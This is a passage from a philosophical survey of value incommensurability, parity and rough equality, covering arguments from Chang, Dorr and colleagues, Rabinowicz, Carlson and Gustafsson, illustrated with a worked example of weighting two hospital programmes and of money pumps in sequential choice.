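A hard case might instead be like the two heaps of sand, where one is heavier but nobody can see which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Forrester (2022) for the possibility that options only seem incommensurable because of limits on what we can know. With enough knowledge we might be able to rank them and even say how much better one is, but that knowledge may be difficult or impossible to get. Donald Regan reaches a similar view by arguing from the requirements of practical reason that goodness, in G. E. Moore's sense, allows a complete ranking.

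The manager could be ignorant of two different things. She might not know enough about the programmes, such as how many patients will turn up or whether a treatment works as well in poorer districts. She might also not know how much fair access is really worth. A trial could resolve the first kind of ignorance but not the second. Suppose the correct weight for fair access is 1.1. Programme B then scores 12.8 and programme A scores 12.4, so B is better. If A's life-years score rises to 8.1, its total is 12.5 and B is still better. If it rises to 8.5, A's total is 12.9 and A is better. But if the manager knows only that the weight is between 0.8 and 1.25, she cannot tell that the ranking has changed. She can be sure that A is better only once its life-years score passes 9.

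So ignorance explains just as well as incommensurability why a small improvement doesn't settle which programme is better. But if she is merely ignorant, the improvement should raise her confidence. If every weight in the range seems equally likely to her, she should think that A has a 44% chance of being better than B and that A+ has a 50% chance. Someone who thinks the programmes are incommensurable has no reason to think A+ is more likely than A to be better than B, unless she is also unsure how far the incommensurability extends.

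It is harder to explain what could make 1.1 the correct weight rather than 1.09 or 1.11. Dorr and colleagues find versions of this worry in several authors and call them "tradeoff arguments". The economist John Maynard Keynes, for example, imagined three sets of experiments, each meant to establish a general claim. The first set is the largest, the second varies the conditions most carefully, and the third supports a broader claim. Keynes thought there was no answer to which claim was the most probable, because we have no way to weigh these advantages against each other. If nothing favours one way of weighing over another, it is hard to see how there could be a hidden fact about which option is better.

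Some philosophers accept hidden facts of this kind for every vague word. According to *epistemicism*, which Timothy Williamson has defended, an exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, and we can't know what it is. An epistemicist has no special reason to object to an exact but unknowable weight for fairness. Most other people will find the exact weight and the exact number of hairs equally hard to believe. The case for ignorance is strongest where the evaluator clearly lacks facts about the options, as in many real decisions. It is much weaker for philosophers' examples, in which the chooser supposedly knows all the relevant facts.

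### Do comparative words require a complete ranking?

Dorr and colleagues argue that completeness is part of the logic of comparative words, just as transitivity is. They defend a principle called *Comparability*, which applies to any adjective F that comes in degrees. If each of two things is at least as F as itself, then at least one of them is at least as F as the other. Requiring each thing to be at least as F as itself excludes noncomparable pairs. For example, the square root of two and the Eiffel Tower are noncomparable in height, because a number has no height and so is not even as tall as itself. The adjective must also keep the same meaning throughout. We can't compare the length of a seminar with the length of Fifth Avenue, because one is a length of time and the other is a distance.

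Their first argument is about inferences people make without hesitation. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's", it seems to follow that Kyle's paper is better. From "Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's", it seems to follow that Kyle's is at least as good. If the papers were incommensurable, both premises would be true and both conclusions false. Yet the inferences seem valid for papers, which have many different merits, and even for invented adjectives.

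An opponent might say that these sentences presuppose that the two papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with the sentence "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−". A speaker could say this without assuming anything about how the papers compare, even if one is better written and the other more accurate. An opponent could also say that people overlook rare exceptions. Dorr and colleagues answer that rules with few exceptions don't normally seem valid. Hardly any food is pecan pie, but nobody thinks that "this is food, so it is not a pecan pie" is a valid inference. They acknowledge in a footnote that the inference about the papers is less compelling when it begins "It is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's", which is a weak point in their evidence. They suggest that a speaker may use such a sentence to reject a way of speaking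 rather than to deny a fact.

### The line between good and not good

Their second argument uses a principle they call *Strong Monotonicity*: if x is good and y is not good, then x is better than y. This seems obvious, but it conflicts with incommensurability. In their example, a series of careers as a clarinettist differ only in salary, each paying $10 a year more than the one before. Someone persuaded by the small-improvement argument should think that for any two neighbours in the series, some legal career is incommensurable with both. Some of the musical careers are good and others are not, so somewhere in the series a career that isn't good is followed by one that is. If the legal career that is supposed to be incommensurable with both is good, it must be better than the first. If it is not good, the second must be better than it. Either way, it is not incommensurable with both.

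One could reply that no incommensurable pair crosses the line between good careers and the rest, but the small-improvement argument looks just as convincing there as anywhere else. The same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best", so there would have to be many such lines, with incommensurability only between them. In 2018, Edmund Tweedy Flanigan and John Halstead used a similar principle to defend a more limited claim, that options must be comparable if epistemicism is correct.

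Gustafsson (2020) rejects Strong Monotonicity for "good" because, together with other assumptions, it excludes incomparability. Carlson and Risberg (2025), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer the arguments that rely on the principle and defend the possibility that some things are incomparable in value.

One can describe a meaning of "good" for which Strong Monotonicity fails. Suppose a programme counts as good only if it scores at least 5 on both life-years and fair access. A programme that scores 5 on both is good, and one that scores 12 on life-years and 4 on fair access is not, but it is far from obvious that the first is better. Dorr and colleagues could object that "good" now means "adequate on life-years and adequate on fairness", which combines two adjectives. They admit that such combinations can violate Comparability. If one book is more edifying and another is more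 entertaining, neither is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. They set these phrases aside because other rules of comparison fail for them too. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether "good overall" works like a single adjective such as "heavy" or like a combination of adjectives.

Dorr and colleagues also assume that "at least as good as" is transitive, and recent work in linguistics casts doubt on this. *Comparative vagueness* (2026) argues that a comparative can be vague because it is unclear how much of a property makes a difference. It proposes a theory with thresholds, in which neighbouring items in a series can count as equal even when the first and last items do not. Giving up transitivity would weaken both sides, because the small-improvement argument depends on it too.

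Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that even if the ordinary word "better" requires a complete ranking, philosophers could define a more useful relation that doesn't. Dorr and colleagues don't object to new technical terms, but they think the original questions about what is better would remain unanswered. In *Consequences of comparability*, they draw surprising conclusions from their principle, including that everyone has complete preferences and that there is almost always a single thing one ought to do.

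They also need to explain why so many people find the small-improvement argument convincing. One suggestion is that "not" sometimes means "not definitely", as when someone says that a man is not bald but not *not* bald either. They note that many philosophers hedge when they describe hard cases, saying only that we "might claim" or "rationally judge" that neither option is better. Another suggestion is that we compare at different levels of detail. A hiring committee may call two candidates' CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that one more semester of teaching should then make one of them better. The extra semester makes no difference on the coarse scale the committee is using. It does make a difference on a finer scale, but the CVs were probably not equal on that scale to begin with. On this account, the small-improvement argument seems to work because we change scales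 halfway through.

### What a perfectly informed judge would say

Imagine a judge who knows everything about the two hospital programmes and about how people use the word "better", and who never reasons badly. If hard cases are due only to ignorance, she can rank every pair of programmes. She will call two programmes equally good only if they are exactly tied, and any improvement to one will then make her prefer it. Any other judge with the same knowledge will agree with her.

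If hard cases are vague, and vagueness is not a kind of ignorance, her knowledge won't produce a ranking. She will agree that either A is better, B is better or they are equally good, but decline to say which. As they go through the series of churches, she and another judge might start calling them more impressive than Stonehenge at slightly different points, and neither would be wrong. If the hospital then stipulates that a point of fair access is worth 1.1 points of life-years, she will immediately say that B is better.

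If the programmes are incommensurable, she will say that neither is better and that they are not equally good, and she will mean it literally. She could still work out which programme wins with a weight of 1.1, but she would regard that as answering a different question. According to Dorr and colleagues, no competent judge could call the programmes incommensurable if "not" had its ordinary meaning. Whether she could say which programme is better would depend on which theory of vagueness is correct, and their argument leaves that open.

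Real evaluators can only partly approximate her position. If their hesitation disappears as they learn more about what the programmes would do, it was probably due to ignorance. If it remains, they may still not know how to weigh the two aims, or the case may be vague or incommensurable. It would then help to ask whether they deny that a slightly improved programme A is better than B, or are just unwilling to say that it is.

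## Parity, rough equality and sets of permissible rankings

Suppose the hospital manager knows all she could want to know about both programmes and still firmly denies that a slightly improved programme A is better than B. She then thinks that A and B are incommensurable. This leaves open whether she should also think that they can't be compared. Most people assume that if two things are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. Chang calls this assumption the *Trichotomy Thesis* and rejects it. In *Parity*, Chang (2016) identifies it as the main reason people find parity hard to accept.

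Whether the programmes are on a par or incomparable matters in practice for Chang, because she believes that a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable. If every gap were a case of incomparability, nobody could justify choosing one career over another when neither was better, but such choices may be justifiable if many gaps are cases of parity.

### A fourth way of being comparable

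Chang argues for parity by elimination. She uses the small-improvement argument to show that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are sometimes all false of a pair of items. She then argues that some of these pairs are still comparable, and that vagueness doesn't explain these cases. If she is right on all three counts, some other positive relation must hold between the items.

To answer the objection that we are merely ignorant of which option is better, Chang describes someone who tastes a pungent coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Her judgment is harder to explain by ignorance than the one about careers, because nobody is better placed than the drinker to know which drink she finds tastier. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang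 that the memory of the coffee might fade while one drinks the tea. She replied that the example would work equally well with two dresses seen side by side.

An argument by elimination leaves open what parity is. In 1997, Chang described it in terms of differences in value. If one thing is better than another, the difference between them has a size and favours the better one. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither, just as London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart without either being ahead.

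Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that the analogy with distance fails. Length and price are properties of single things, so one novel can be longer than another, but distance belongs only to pairs, and no city is "distancier" than another. If we instead compare a property that underlies the distance, such as how far north each city lies, one city has more of it and the difference again favours one side. The objection leaves open whether parity exists, but it means that the analogy with distance can't explain it.

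### The chaining argument

The case for comparability rests on what Chang calls the chaining argument. She imagines a terrible sculptor, Talentlessi, and a series of sculptors who improve on him little by little until we reach Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
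2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative.
3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only slightly and in only one respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with that sculptor's neighbours.
5. So, applying step 4 again and again, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
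6. By step 1, the relation between them is not "more creative", "less creative" or "equally creative". So there is a fourth relation.

Step 4 applies what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle (the *difference principle* in the rest of this section). According to this principle, if two very different things are comparable, a small change in one respect can't make them incomparable. The principle is appealing because it is hard to believe that a career in hang gliding and a career in corporate law are comparable, but would stop being comparable if the lawyer earned a few dollars more.

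Chang's argument doesn't assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, she could reach her conclusion in one step, since Mozart and Michelangelo are both comparable with Talentlessi. But many people who believe in incomparability would reject transitivity.

Step 3 is complicated because a series of changes in one respect may bring about a change in another. In Chang's example, a lawyer's salary rises gradually from $82,000 to $515,600. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class, which may itself affect how good the career is, so the careers on either side of that point differ in more than pay. Chang answers that she needs only one series in which no other respect changes, and the sculptor series seems to be one. In some other cases, one could give the earlier careers a small amount of the new good, or reduce the improvement needed by gradually worsening the career being compared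 with them.

She also restricts the difference principle. Suppose my well-being can't be weighed against yours, and that one situation is better than another only if it is better for at least one of us and worse for neither. A situation in which you have 10 units of well-being and I have 9 is then incomparable with one in which you have 9 and I have 10. If your well-being in the second situation rises from 9 to 10, that situation becomes better than the first. A small change in one respect turns an incomparable pair into a comparable one, so the principle is false here. Chang concludes that the principle holds only where we compare things by balancing their merits against each other. The chaining argument therefore applies to the hospital's programmes only if years of life can be balanced against fair access.

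### Is the argument a sorites?

Elson compares the chaining argument with an argument about wealth. Someone with £1 is not rich. If someone is not rich, another £1 won't make them rich. So someone with a million pounds is not rich. This is a *sorites* argument. It goes wrong because "rich" has no precise boundary, which makes each small step seem plausible.

Chang noticed the resemblance, but she points out that some good arguments have the same form, such as the proof that every number we reach from 0 by adding 1 is a natural number. She also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, since it doesn't seem to come in degrees the way "rich" does. Her main defence, described in the previous section, is that hard cases don't behave like borderline cases.

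Elson accepts that defence for the sake of argument and replies that the vagueness could be elsewhere. Perhaps Mozart and Michelangelo are clearly incomparable, while some much weaker sculptor is a borderline case of being less creative than Mozart. The boundary between comparable and incomparable sculptors would then be vague, like the boundary of "rich". On this view, we should expect the difference principle to seem compelling even though it is false, just as it seems compelling that £1 can't make anyone rich.

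Chang has a further argument that might seem to exclude this, but it doesn't apply to the sculptors on Elson's vague boundary. She argues that if it is clearly false that either thing is better and clearly false that they are equal, it can be unclear whether they are comparable only if some fourth relation might hold between them, which would mean that parity is possible. The sculptors on Elson's boundary don't meet the first condition, because it is unclear whether "less creative than Mozart" is false of them. Broome's collapsing principle would exclude a boundary of this kind, but Elson is one of its critics.

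If the boundary is sharp instead, there is a last sculptor in the series who is comparable with Mozart, which contradicts the difference principle. Someone who believes in the sharp boundary will therefore reject step 4, and the chaining argument gives them no reason to reconsider beyond the principle's initial appeal. Elson concludes that no chaining argument can succeed. He doesn't claim to have refuted parity, or even to have shown that the argument is definitely a sorites. The argument about wealth must contain a mistake because we know that a millionaire is rich, but we don't similarly know that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

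In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang allows that vagueness arises when we have to draw a line among similar things. If we add perfume drop by drop to something that smells disgusting, it is vague when the smell stops being disgusting. She argues that comparing two very different lives does not involve drawing such a line. Her argument is a reply to people who think that hard cases are vague, but it is less effective against Elson, whose vague boundary runs through a series of sculptors who are nearly alike.

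### What might change along the chain

Elson explains why the difference principle could look true while being false. Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, tries to explain what makes it false. He scores careers on salary and working environment. Career A scores 10 and 5, career B scores 5 and 10, and career C scores 1 and 5. B is better than C in both respects, so it is better overall, and no one needs to weigh salary against environment to see this. If C's salary score rises gradually to match A's, the improved career overtakes B on salary once its score passes 5, but stays behind on environment. Comparing them then requires a trade-off, and the two sides disagree about whether a trade-off is possible. The same problem may affect Chang's example, since Talentlessi seems to be worse than Mozart in every respect that matters to creativity.

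Chang could start with a career that pays a few cents more than B but has a much worse environment, so that B is surely better. Boot replies that we can ignore a few cents without weighing them against anything. If the extra pay is large enough to matter, the claim that B is better already assumes that salary and environment can be traded off.

She might answer that some trade-offs are obvious. For example, a career with a superb working environment is better than one with a dreadful environment and somewhat higher pay, even if the difference is significant. Boot doubts that it would be irrational to take the better-paid job, but grants this for the sake of argument. The choice between these careers is then rationally settled, while the choice between A and B remains open. Since several philosophers regard this openness as a sign of incomparability, the small steps may have changed something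 relevant.

Boot's reply here seems weaker than his others. If a better environment can outweigh a significant difference in pay, the two respects can be balanced at least sometimes, and he needs to explain why they can't be when the amounts are closer. He suggests that a very large difference may dwarf a smaller one, so that no balancing takes place. But dwarfing is a matter of degree, so on this explanation the boundary between comparability and incomparability would presumably be vague, as Elson describes.

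Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2016) raises the concern that Chang's difference principle leaves little room for incomparability. Chang thinks that an excellent example of one kind of thing is almost always comparable with a very poor example of another. If small steps preserve comparability, then almost any two things that a series of small steps can connect to such a pair are also comparable. Chang would have to reply that incomparability remains possible wherever we can't balance the merits of two things. But people who think that careers or artists are incomparable usually think so because they doubt that the merits can be balanced, so they have no reason to accept the principle in the disputed cases.

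The chaining argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who already believes the options are incomparable. It may still explain fairly well why others think Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared.

### Rough equality and imprecision

James Griffin and Derek Parfit had already suggested that two things might be comparable without being precisely ranked, and called such things *roughly equal*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the term, two things are roughly equal if neither is worse and a third thing can be better than one of them without being better than the other. Parfit's First Poet and Novelist are roughly equal, with the Second Poet as the third thing. The term doesn't imply, as it would in ordinary English, that the difference between two things is small or that it doesn't much matter which one we choose. The First Poet's and the Novelist's books may have almost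 nothing in common, and the prize may matter a great deal.

Griffin and Parfit seem to differ about the source of the roughness. The encyclopedia lists Griffin among those who think that indeterminacy explains apparent cases of incommensurability. Parfit, who later wrote of "evaluative imprecision" and of things being "imprecisely equally as good", attributes the roughness neither to vague concepts nor to vagueness in the world itself, which leaves largely open what imprecision is.

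Chang interprets Parfit as keeping the three traditional relations (better, worse and equal) and allowing each to be precise or rough, which would give six relations, such as precisely better and roughly equal. Parity is supposed to be a different kind of relation, not a less exact version of equality. The encyclopedia attributes another interpretation to Chang, on which the First Poet and the Novelist are roughly equal when one of them is better, but by no definite amount. This fits badly with Parfit's description of the case, in which neither writer is worse.

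The two views are hard to tell apart in practice. Parfit introduced rough equality to resist an argument about ever larger populations, and Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, uses parity for the same purpose. On both views, A+ can be better than A without being better than B. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity and imprecise equality in the same way.

### Preferences that reason requires or permits

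Rabinowicz's definition, which develops an idea of Joshua Gert's from 2004, tries to explain parity without an unfamiliar kind of difference. It belongs to a family of theories on which a thing is good if it is fitting to favour it. For comparisons, the fitting attitude is preference, and reason can either require a preference or merely permit it:

- X is *better* than Y if and only if reason requires us to prefer X to Y.
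- X and Y are *equally good* if and only if reason requires us to be indifferent between them.
- X and Y are *on a par* if and only if reason permits us to prefer X to Y and also permits us to prefer Y to X.
- X and Y are *incomparable* if and only if reason requires us neither to prefer one of them nor to be indifferent.

If Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par, one critic may prefer Mozart's achievement and another Michelangelo's, and neither is making a mistake. The definition also explains why a small improvement to one option need not make it better than the other. Every reasonable person prefers the banker's career with the extra $500 a month to the same career without it. But some reasonable people prefer the artist's career to both versions of the banker's, and others prefer either version of the banker's career to the artist's. The better-paid banking career is therefore better than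 the original one, and both are on a par with the artist's career.

The definitions allow for more than four relations. Someone comparing X and Y can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent, or not rank them. Each of these four responses is either rationally permissible or not, which gives 16 combinations. Excluding the one in which no response is permissible leaves 15. "Better", "worse", "equally good" and "incomparable" are the four in which exactly one response is permissible. Parity covers another four, in which it is permissible to prefer X and permissible to prefer Y, while indifference and not ranking them may each be permissible or not.

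The remaining seven have no everyday names. In one of them, it is rationally permissible to prefer X or to be indifferent, but not to prefer Y. Rabinowicz presents the 15 only as logical possibilities, and some may never occur. But if his approach is right, Chang's list of four is too short unless something rules out the others.

Chang's account still differs from this one in two ways. She thinks that even if we could list every eligible way of weighing originality against technical skill, a further question would remain about which weighting, if any, to adopt. On Rabinowicz's account, reason may permit several weightings, and the critics needn't settle on one. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* also defends, against Gert, the view that parity is a basic relation. Defining parity in terms of permitted preferences would make it depend on something more basic.

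Johan Gustafsson raises a different objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Rabinowicz hopes to accept a fourth value relation while keeping the usual three preference relations. Gustafsson argues that if Chang's argument for parity works for value, a similar argument works for preference. Suppose someone plainly prefers Mozart's music to Talentlessi's sculptures, and we improve the sculptures in small steps until they match Michelangelo's. If no small improvement can leave her with no comparative attitude at all, she must still have one at the end, and it may be neither preference nor indifference. Chang accepts this result, and concludes in her 2002 article that a chooser can have attitudes other than preferring one option, preferring the other or being indifferent.

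Rabinowicz could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the chaining argument in both cases, but he would then need another reason to think that hard cases are comparable. One might be that reasonable people can prefer either option, but Boot regards this as a sign of incomparability. The dispute is therefore partly about which of these patterns of permitted preference to call "comparability".

### Replacing one ranking with many

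Economists arrived at a similar structure in a different way. Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) showed that, under certain conditions, a single utility function can represent an incomplete ranking in one direction. If someone prefers A to B, A gets the higher number. But we can't infer her preferences from the numbers, because the function also gives numbers to options she hasn't ranked against each other.

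A set of functions can avoid this loss. Efe Ok's *Utility Representation of an Incomplete Preference Relation* (2002) gave conditions for representing an incomplete ranking this way. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok extended the approach to gambles. They showed that if someone's preferences meet the usual conditions apart from completeness, there is a set of utility functions such that she ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Each function alone would rank every pair of gambles, but when the functions disagree about a pair, she has no ranking of it.

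The same idea applies to value if each function represents a permissible ranking. Suppose reasonable people agree that the hospital should weight life-years by w and fair access by 1 − w, but that w may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A point of fair access is then worth 1.5 points of life-years when w is 0.4, and two-thirds of a point when w is 0.6. The table shows what happens to programme A, which scores 8 and 4, if only its score for life-years changes.

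| Programme (life-years, fair access) | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.6 | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (4, 8) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 | |
| Weaker A (6.5, 4) | 5.0 | 5.25 | 5.5 | Worse |
| A (8, 4) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 | Incommensurable |
| A+ (8.5, 4) | 5.8 | 6.25 | 6.7 | Incommensurable |
| Stronger A (10, 4) | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 | Tied at 0.4, ahead elsewhere |
| Stronger A (10.5, 4) | 6.6 | 7.25 | 7.9 | Better |

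A+ has a higher total than A at every permissible weight, so it is better than A. But it still has a lower total than B when w is 0.4. An improved version of A must beat B at that weight to be better at every weight, because 0.4 is where its advantage in life-years counts least. If its life-years score is x, then 0.4x + 2.4 must exceed 6.4, so x must exceed 10. If A's score instead falls below about 6.67, A is worse than B at every weight. Between those scores, A ranks higher at some permissible weights and B at others, and a small improvement usually doesn't change that.

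(Exactly 10 is a special case. If "better" means ahead at every weight, the programme is not yet better than B, because they tie at 0.4. Reason permits indifference or a preference for A, but not a preference for B, which is one of Rabinowicz's unnamed relations. Economists who start from "at least as good as" would already call it better.)

The previous section used a narrower band of weights to illustrate vagueness. The same arithmetic can be interpreted differently here. If "better overall" is vague, it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. If the weights instead stand for permissible rankings, it is false that A is better, because reason doesn't require anyone to prefer A. We can't determine from the numbers which interpretation is right, or whether to call A and B on a par or incomparable.

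The programmes have to be compared under each permissible weighting. Every permissible ranking puts A+ ahead of A, even though their ranges of total value overlap, with A's running from 5.6 to 6.4 and A+'s from 5.8 to 6.7. A simpler model that called one programme better only if its whole range was higher would not count A+ as better. Chang argues, with a mathematical proof, that representing values by intervals is incompatible with parity.

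The model also assumes that raising one score without changing the other always makes a programme better. Chang denies that this is true of value in general, because a life with more pleasure but no more of anything else might be worse for being unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, reply that balance should then have its own score. They imagine a life that scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another that scores 100 and 50. If we score balance as minus twice the gap between the two, the first life gets 0 and the second gets −100. The second life is now worse in one respect, so it does not dominate the first, and the example no longer shows that a dominant option can be worse overall. The hospital manager should therefore check that her two scores include everything she cares about before she treats A+ as an improvement.

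### Carlson's definition

Having rejected the analogy with distance, Carlson defines parity using only the relation "better than". A is "almost better" than B if A is not better than B, but either everything better than A is also better than B or everything worse than B is also worse than A. A and B are on a par if neither is better than the other and there is some third thing, C, that meets one of two conditions. Either C is better than one of them and almost better than the other, or one of them is better than C and the other is almost better than C.

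The programme scoring exactly 10 and 4 can serve as the third thing in Carlson's definition. It is better than A but not better than B, because it ties with B at one weight. Anything better than this programme, however, ranks above B at every weight. A and B are therefore on a par.

Carlson's definition gives parity the logical features Chang wants. Parity holds in both directions, and nothing is on a par with itself. Parity is also not transitive, since A and A+ can both be on a par with B while A+ is better than A. But Carlson relies on the chaining argument to show that things meeting his definition are comparable. He claims only that if parity exists, roughly as Chang conceives it, it can be defined this way. Anyone who rejects the chaining argument can accept the definition as describing one kind of incomparability.

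### Degrees of commensurability

Two options, A and A+, can both be incommensurable with B even though A+ seems closer to being better than B. Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz try to capture this difference in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2022). They start from the set of permissible preference orderings and define degrees to which one thing approximates to being better than another. One thing might then be "almost better" than another, in a different sense from Carlson's.

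A simple way to measure this in the hospital's case is by the share of permissible weights at which a programme beats B. Programme A beats B when w is above 0.5, which is half of the band. A+ does so when w is above about 0.47, or 65% of the band. With a life-years score of 9, the share rises to 78%. These shares are not probabilities that the programme is better, because if all the weights are permissible, there is no single correct weight for the manager to be unsure about, and she can be certain that neither programme is better.

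The percentages depend on how we describe the weights. We could instead describe them by how many points of life-years one point of fair access is worth, which ranges from two-thirds to one and a half. The permissible rankings are the same, but A+ now beats B over 55% of the range instead of 65%, and A beats B over 40% instead of 50%. Anyone who says that A+ is better to degree 0.65 would have to justify counting the rankings one way rather than the other.

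Some comparisons of degree don't depend on this. The programme scoring 9 and 4 beats B at every weight where A+ does, and at some others. It is therefore closer than A+ to being better than B on any measure that gives those other weights some importance.

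## Choosing when neither option is better

Even if programmes A and B are incommensurable, the hospital has to fund one of them, because funding neither would be worse than funding either. Which programme it may choose depends on how the ranking should guide its choice.

### Three rules for a single choice

The strictest rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *optimization*, is that we may choose an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative. The economist Amartya Sen defended a weaker rule, *maximization*, on which we may choose an option if no alternative is better. The two rules agree in a complete ranking, because if B isn't better than A, then A is at least as good as B. Under Chang's rule, *comparativism*, facts about how the options compare can justify a choice, and she counts parity among those facts.

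The table shows what each rule permits. A− is a slightly worse version of programme A, which scores 7.5 on life-years and 4 on fair access.

| Options | Optimization | Maximization | Comparativism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A− | A | A | A |
| A and B, if on a par | Neither | Either | Either |
| A and B, if incomparable | Neither | Either | Neither |

Optimization is hard to accept here because it forbids everything the hospital could do. The hospital may not fund A or B, because neither is at least as good as the other. Funding nothing is also forbidden, so the rule treats it the same as funding A, even though funding A seems reasonable and funding nothing doesn't. Comparativism has the same result if the programmes are incomparable.

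Raz argues that if there are reasons for each of two incommensurable options, reason supports choosing either. A comparativist could reply that the manager needs a reason to choose A *rather than B*, and that the life-years A would save are only a reason to choose A. But all three rules let us pick either of two exactly equal options, even though we have no reason to choose one rather than the other. It isn't clear why we should need such a reason when there is a gap in the ranking.

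The encyclopedia suggests that if the difficulty is due to vagueness, it may be indeterminate which programme the hospital is justified in choosing, and if it is due to ignorance, the manager may not know enough to make a justified choice. Some philosophers, called *satisficers*, avoid the problem by denying that we must look for the best option. They think a good enough option is sometimes sufficient, and both programmes may be good enough. But if A is available at the same price as A−, and both are good enough, satisficing seems to let the hospital take A−, which is strange for an institution that is supposed to benefit its patients.

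Maximization therefore seems the most workable of these rules for a single choice. Its main difficulty appears when one choice follows another.

### A series of harmless swaps

Suppose the hospital is about to fund A, and the health ministry offers to pay for B instead. Neither is better, so maximization lets the hospital accept. The ministry then offers A− in place of B. Over the same range of weights on life-years, 0.4 to 0.6, A−'s score rises from 5.4 to 6.1 while B's falls from 6.4 to 5.6. Again neither is better, so the hospital may accept. But A− is worse than A at every weight. If the ministry charges a small fee to switch back to A, the hospital has good reason to pay it, and it ends up with A again but less money.

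This is a money pump like the one for circular preferences, except that the hospital's ranking is transitive. Maximization would have forbidden A− if the ministry had offered all three programmes at once. It permits A− only because A is no longer available when the hospital chooses between A− and B. Comparativism has the same problem if the programmes are on a par.

One reply is that the reasons for choosing an option also count against constantly switching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who keeps changing between law and music. This person never really has either career, and success in a career takes some commitment. Nien-hê Hsieh adds that a successful career may require a person to value what is distinctive about it. Once a musician values music in this way, the merits of a legal career may no longer apply to her as they did before.

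The same is true of a hospital that trains nurses for one programme and then closes it. But the ministry could make all its offers in one morning, before anyone has hired a nurse. A small loss from switching wouldn't stop the pump either. If moving from A to B lost 0.2 points of life-years, the resulting programme would score 3.8 and 8, which is still incommensurable with A. Switching would be worse at every weight only if the loss exceeded 2 points. Hsieh's reply therefore explains why people don't cycle between careers, but it doesn't help with choices that are easy to reverse.

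Broome doubts that choosing always changes the value of the options. He suggests that someone who chooses law over music has also decided against any less successful musical career, so if one comes up later, she should stay in law. She may change her mind, as long as she repudiates her earlier choice. She might end up worse off than she could have been, but Broome denies that this is irrational in itself. It would be puzzling, though, to endorse both decisions at the same time.

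On this view, a hospital manager who gives up A for B and then takes A− should admit that she now thinks the first swap was a mistake. That seems to describe her state of mind correctly, but it doesn't protect the hospital, since the ministry gains just as much whether or not she repudiates each decision. It is also unclear who should repudiate the first swap if one manager made it and her successor makes the second. Chang answers that people can create a reason to stay with an option by committing themselves to it.

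### Should the past make a difference?

The simplest protection is never to accept anything worse than an option already turned down. After giving up A, the manager may keep B, but she may not take A−. She can follow this rule without deciding that B is better than A−, as long as she remembers that she turned down A.

Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that rational preferences are complete, and he relies on a principle that rules out this protection. The principle is that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. When the ministry offers A− in exchange for B, programme A is no longer available, so the manager should choose as if it never had been. If her preferences don't rank B against A−, she may then take A−. Her preferences therefore permit a sequence of choices that ends with A−, even if she foresaw the whole sequence and could have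 kept A.

This couldn't happen if the manager's ranking were complete and transitive. If B were at least as good as A, it would be better than A−, and she would refuse the second swap. If A were better than B, she would refuse the first.

The argument is weaker in one respect than the money pump for circular preferences, in which the stamp collector has a reason to make every trade. The hospital manager has no reason to make either swap and can stop whenever she likes. To conclude that her preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs to claim that rational preferences must rule out even the possibility of a needless loss.

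The philosopher Elliott Thornley recommends the simple protection in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He points out that it never makes an agent act against her preferences, because it only excludes one of two options she hasn't ranked. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen formally states a related rule for whole plans of action and argues that agents who follow it avoid money pumps without completing their preferences.

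This conflicts with Gustafsson's principle. Suppose two hospitals are about to fund B, and the ministry offers each A−. One gave up A yesterday and the other never had the option. Thornley's policy allows only the second to accept, although both now face the same options. Gustafsson would say that the first hospital is letting a lost opportunity influence it. But this seems less objectionable than continuing a failing project because of the money already spent on it. The first hospital loses nothing by refusing A−, since A− isn't better than B. It is choosing between two acceptable options, and people make such choices on all sorts of grounds. Gustafsson's principle is much more plausible as a ban on letting the past outweigh a real advantage than as a ban on letting it settle a choice where neither option is better.

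The policy has a drawback, because each refusal narrows what an agent may choose later. If the hospital turns down A+, which scores 8.5 points for life-years, to keep B, it is no longer allowed to accept A, which it could have accepted before. Over many choices, it might increasingly behave as if it had a complete ranking. However, B and A+ remain unranked, and the policy gives the hospital no way to rank them.

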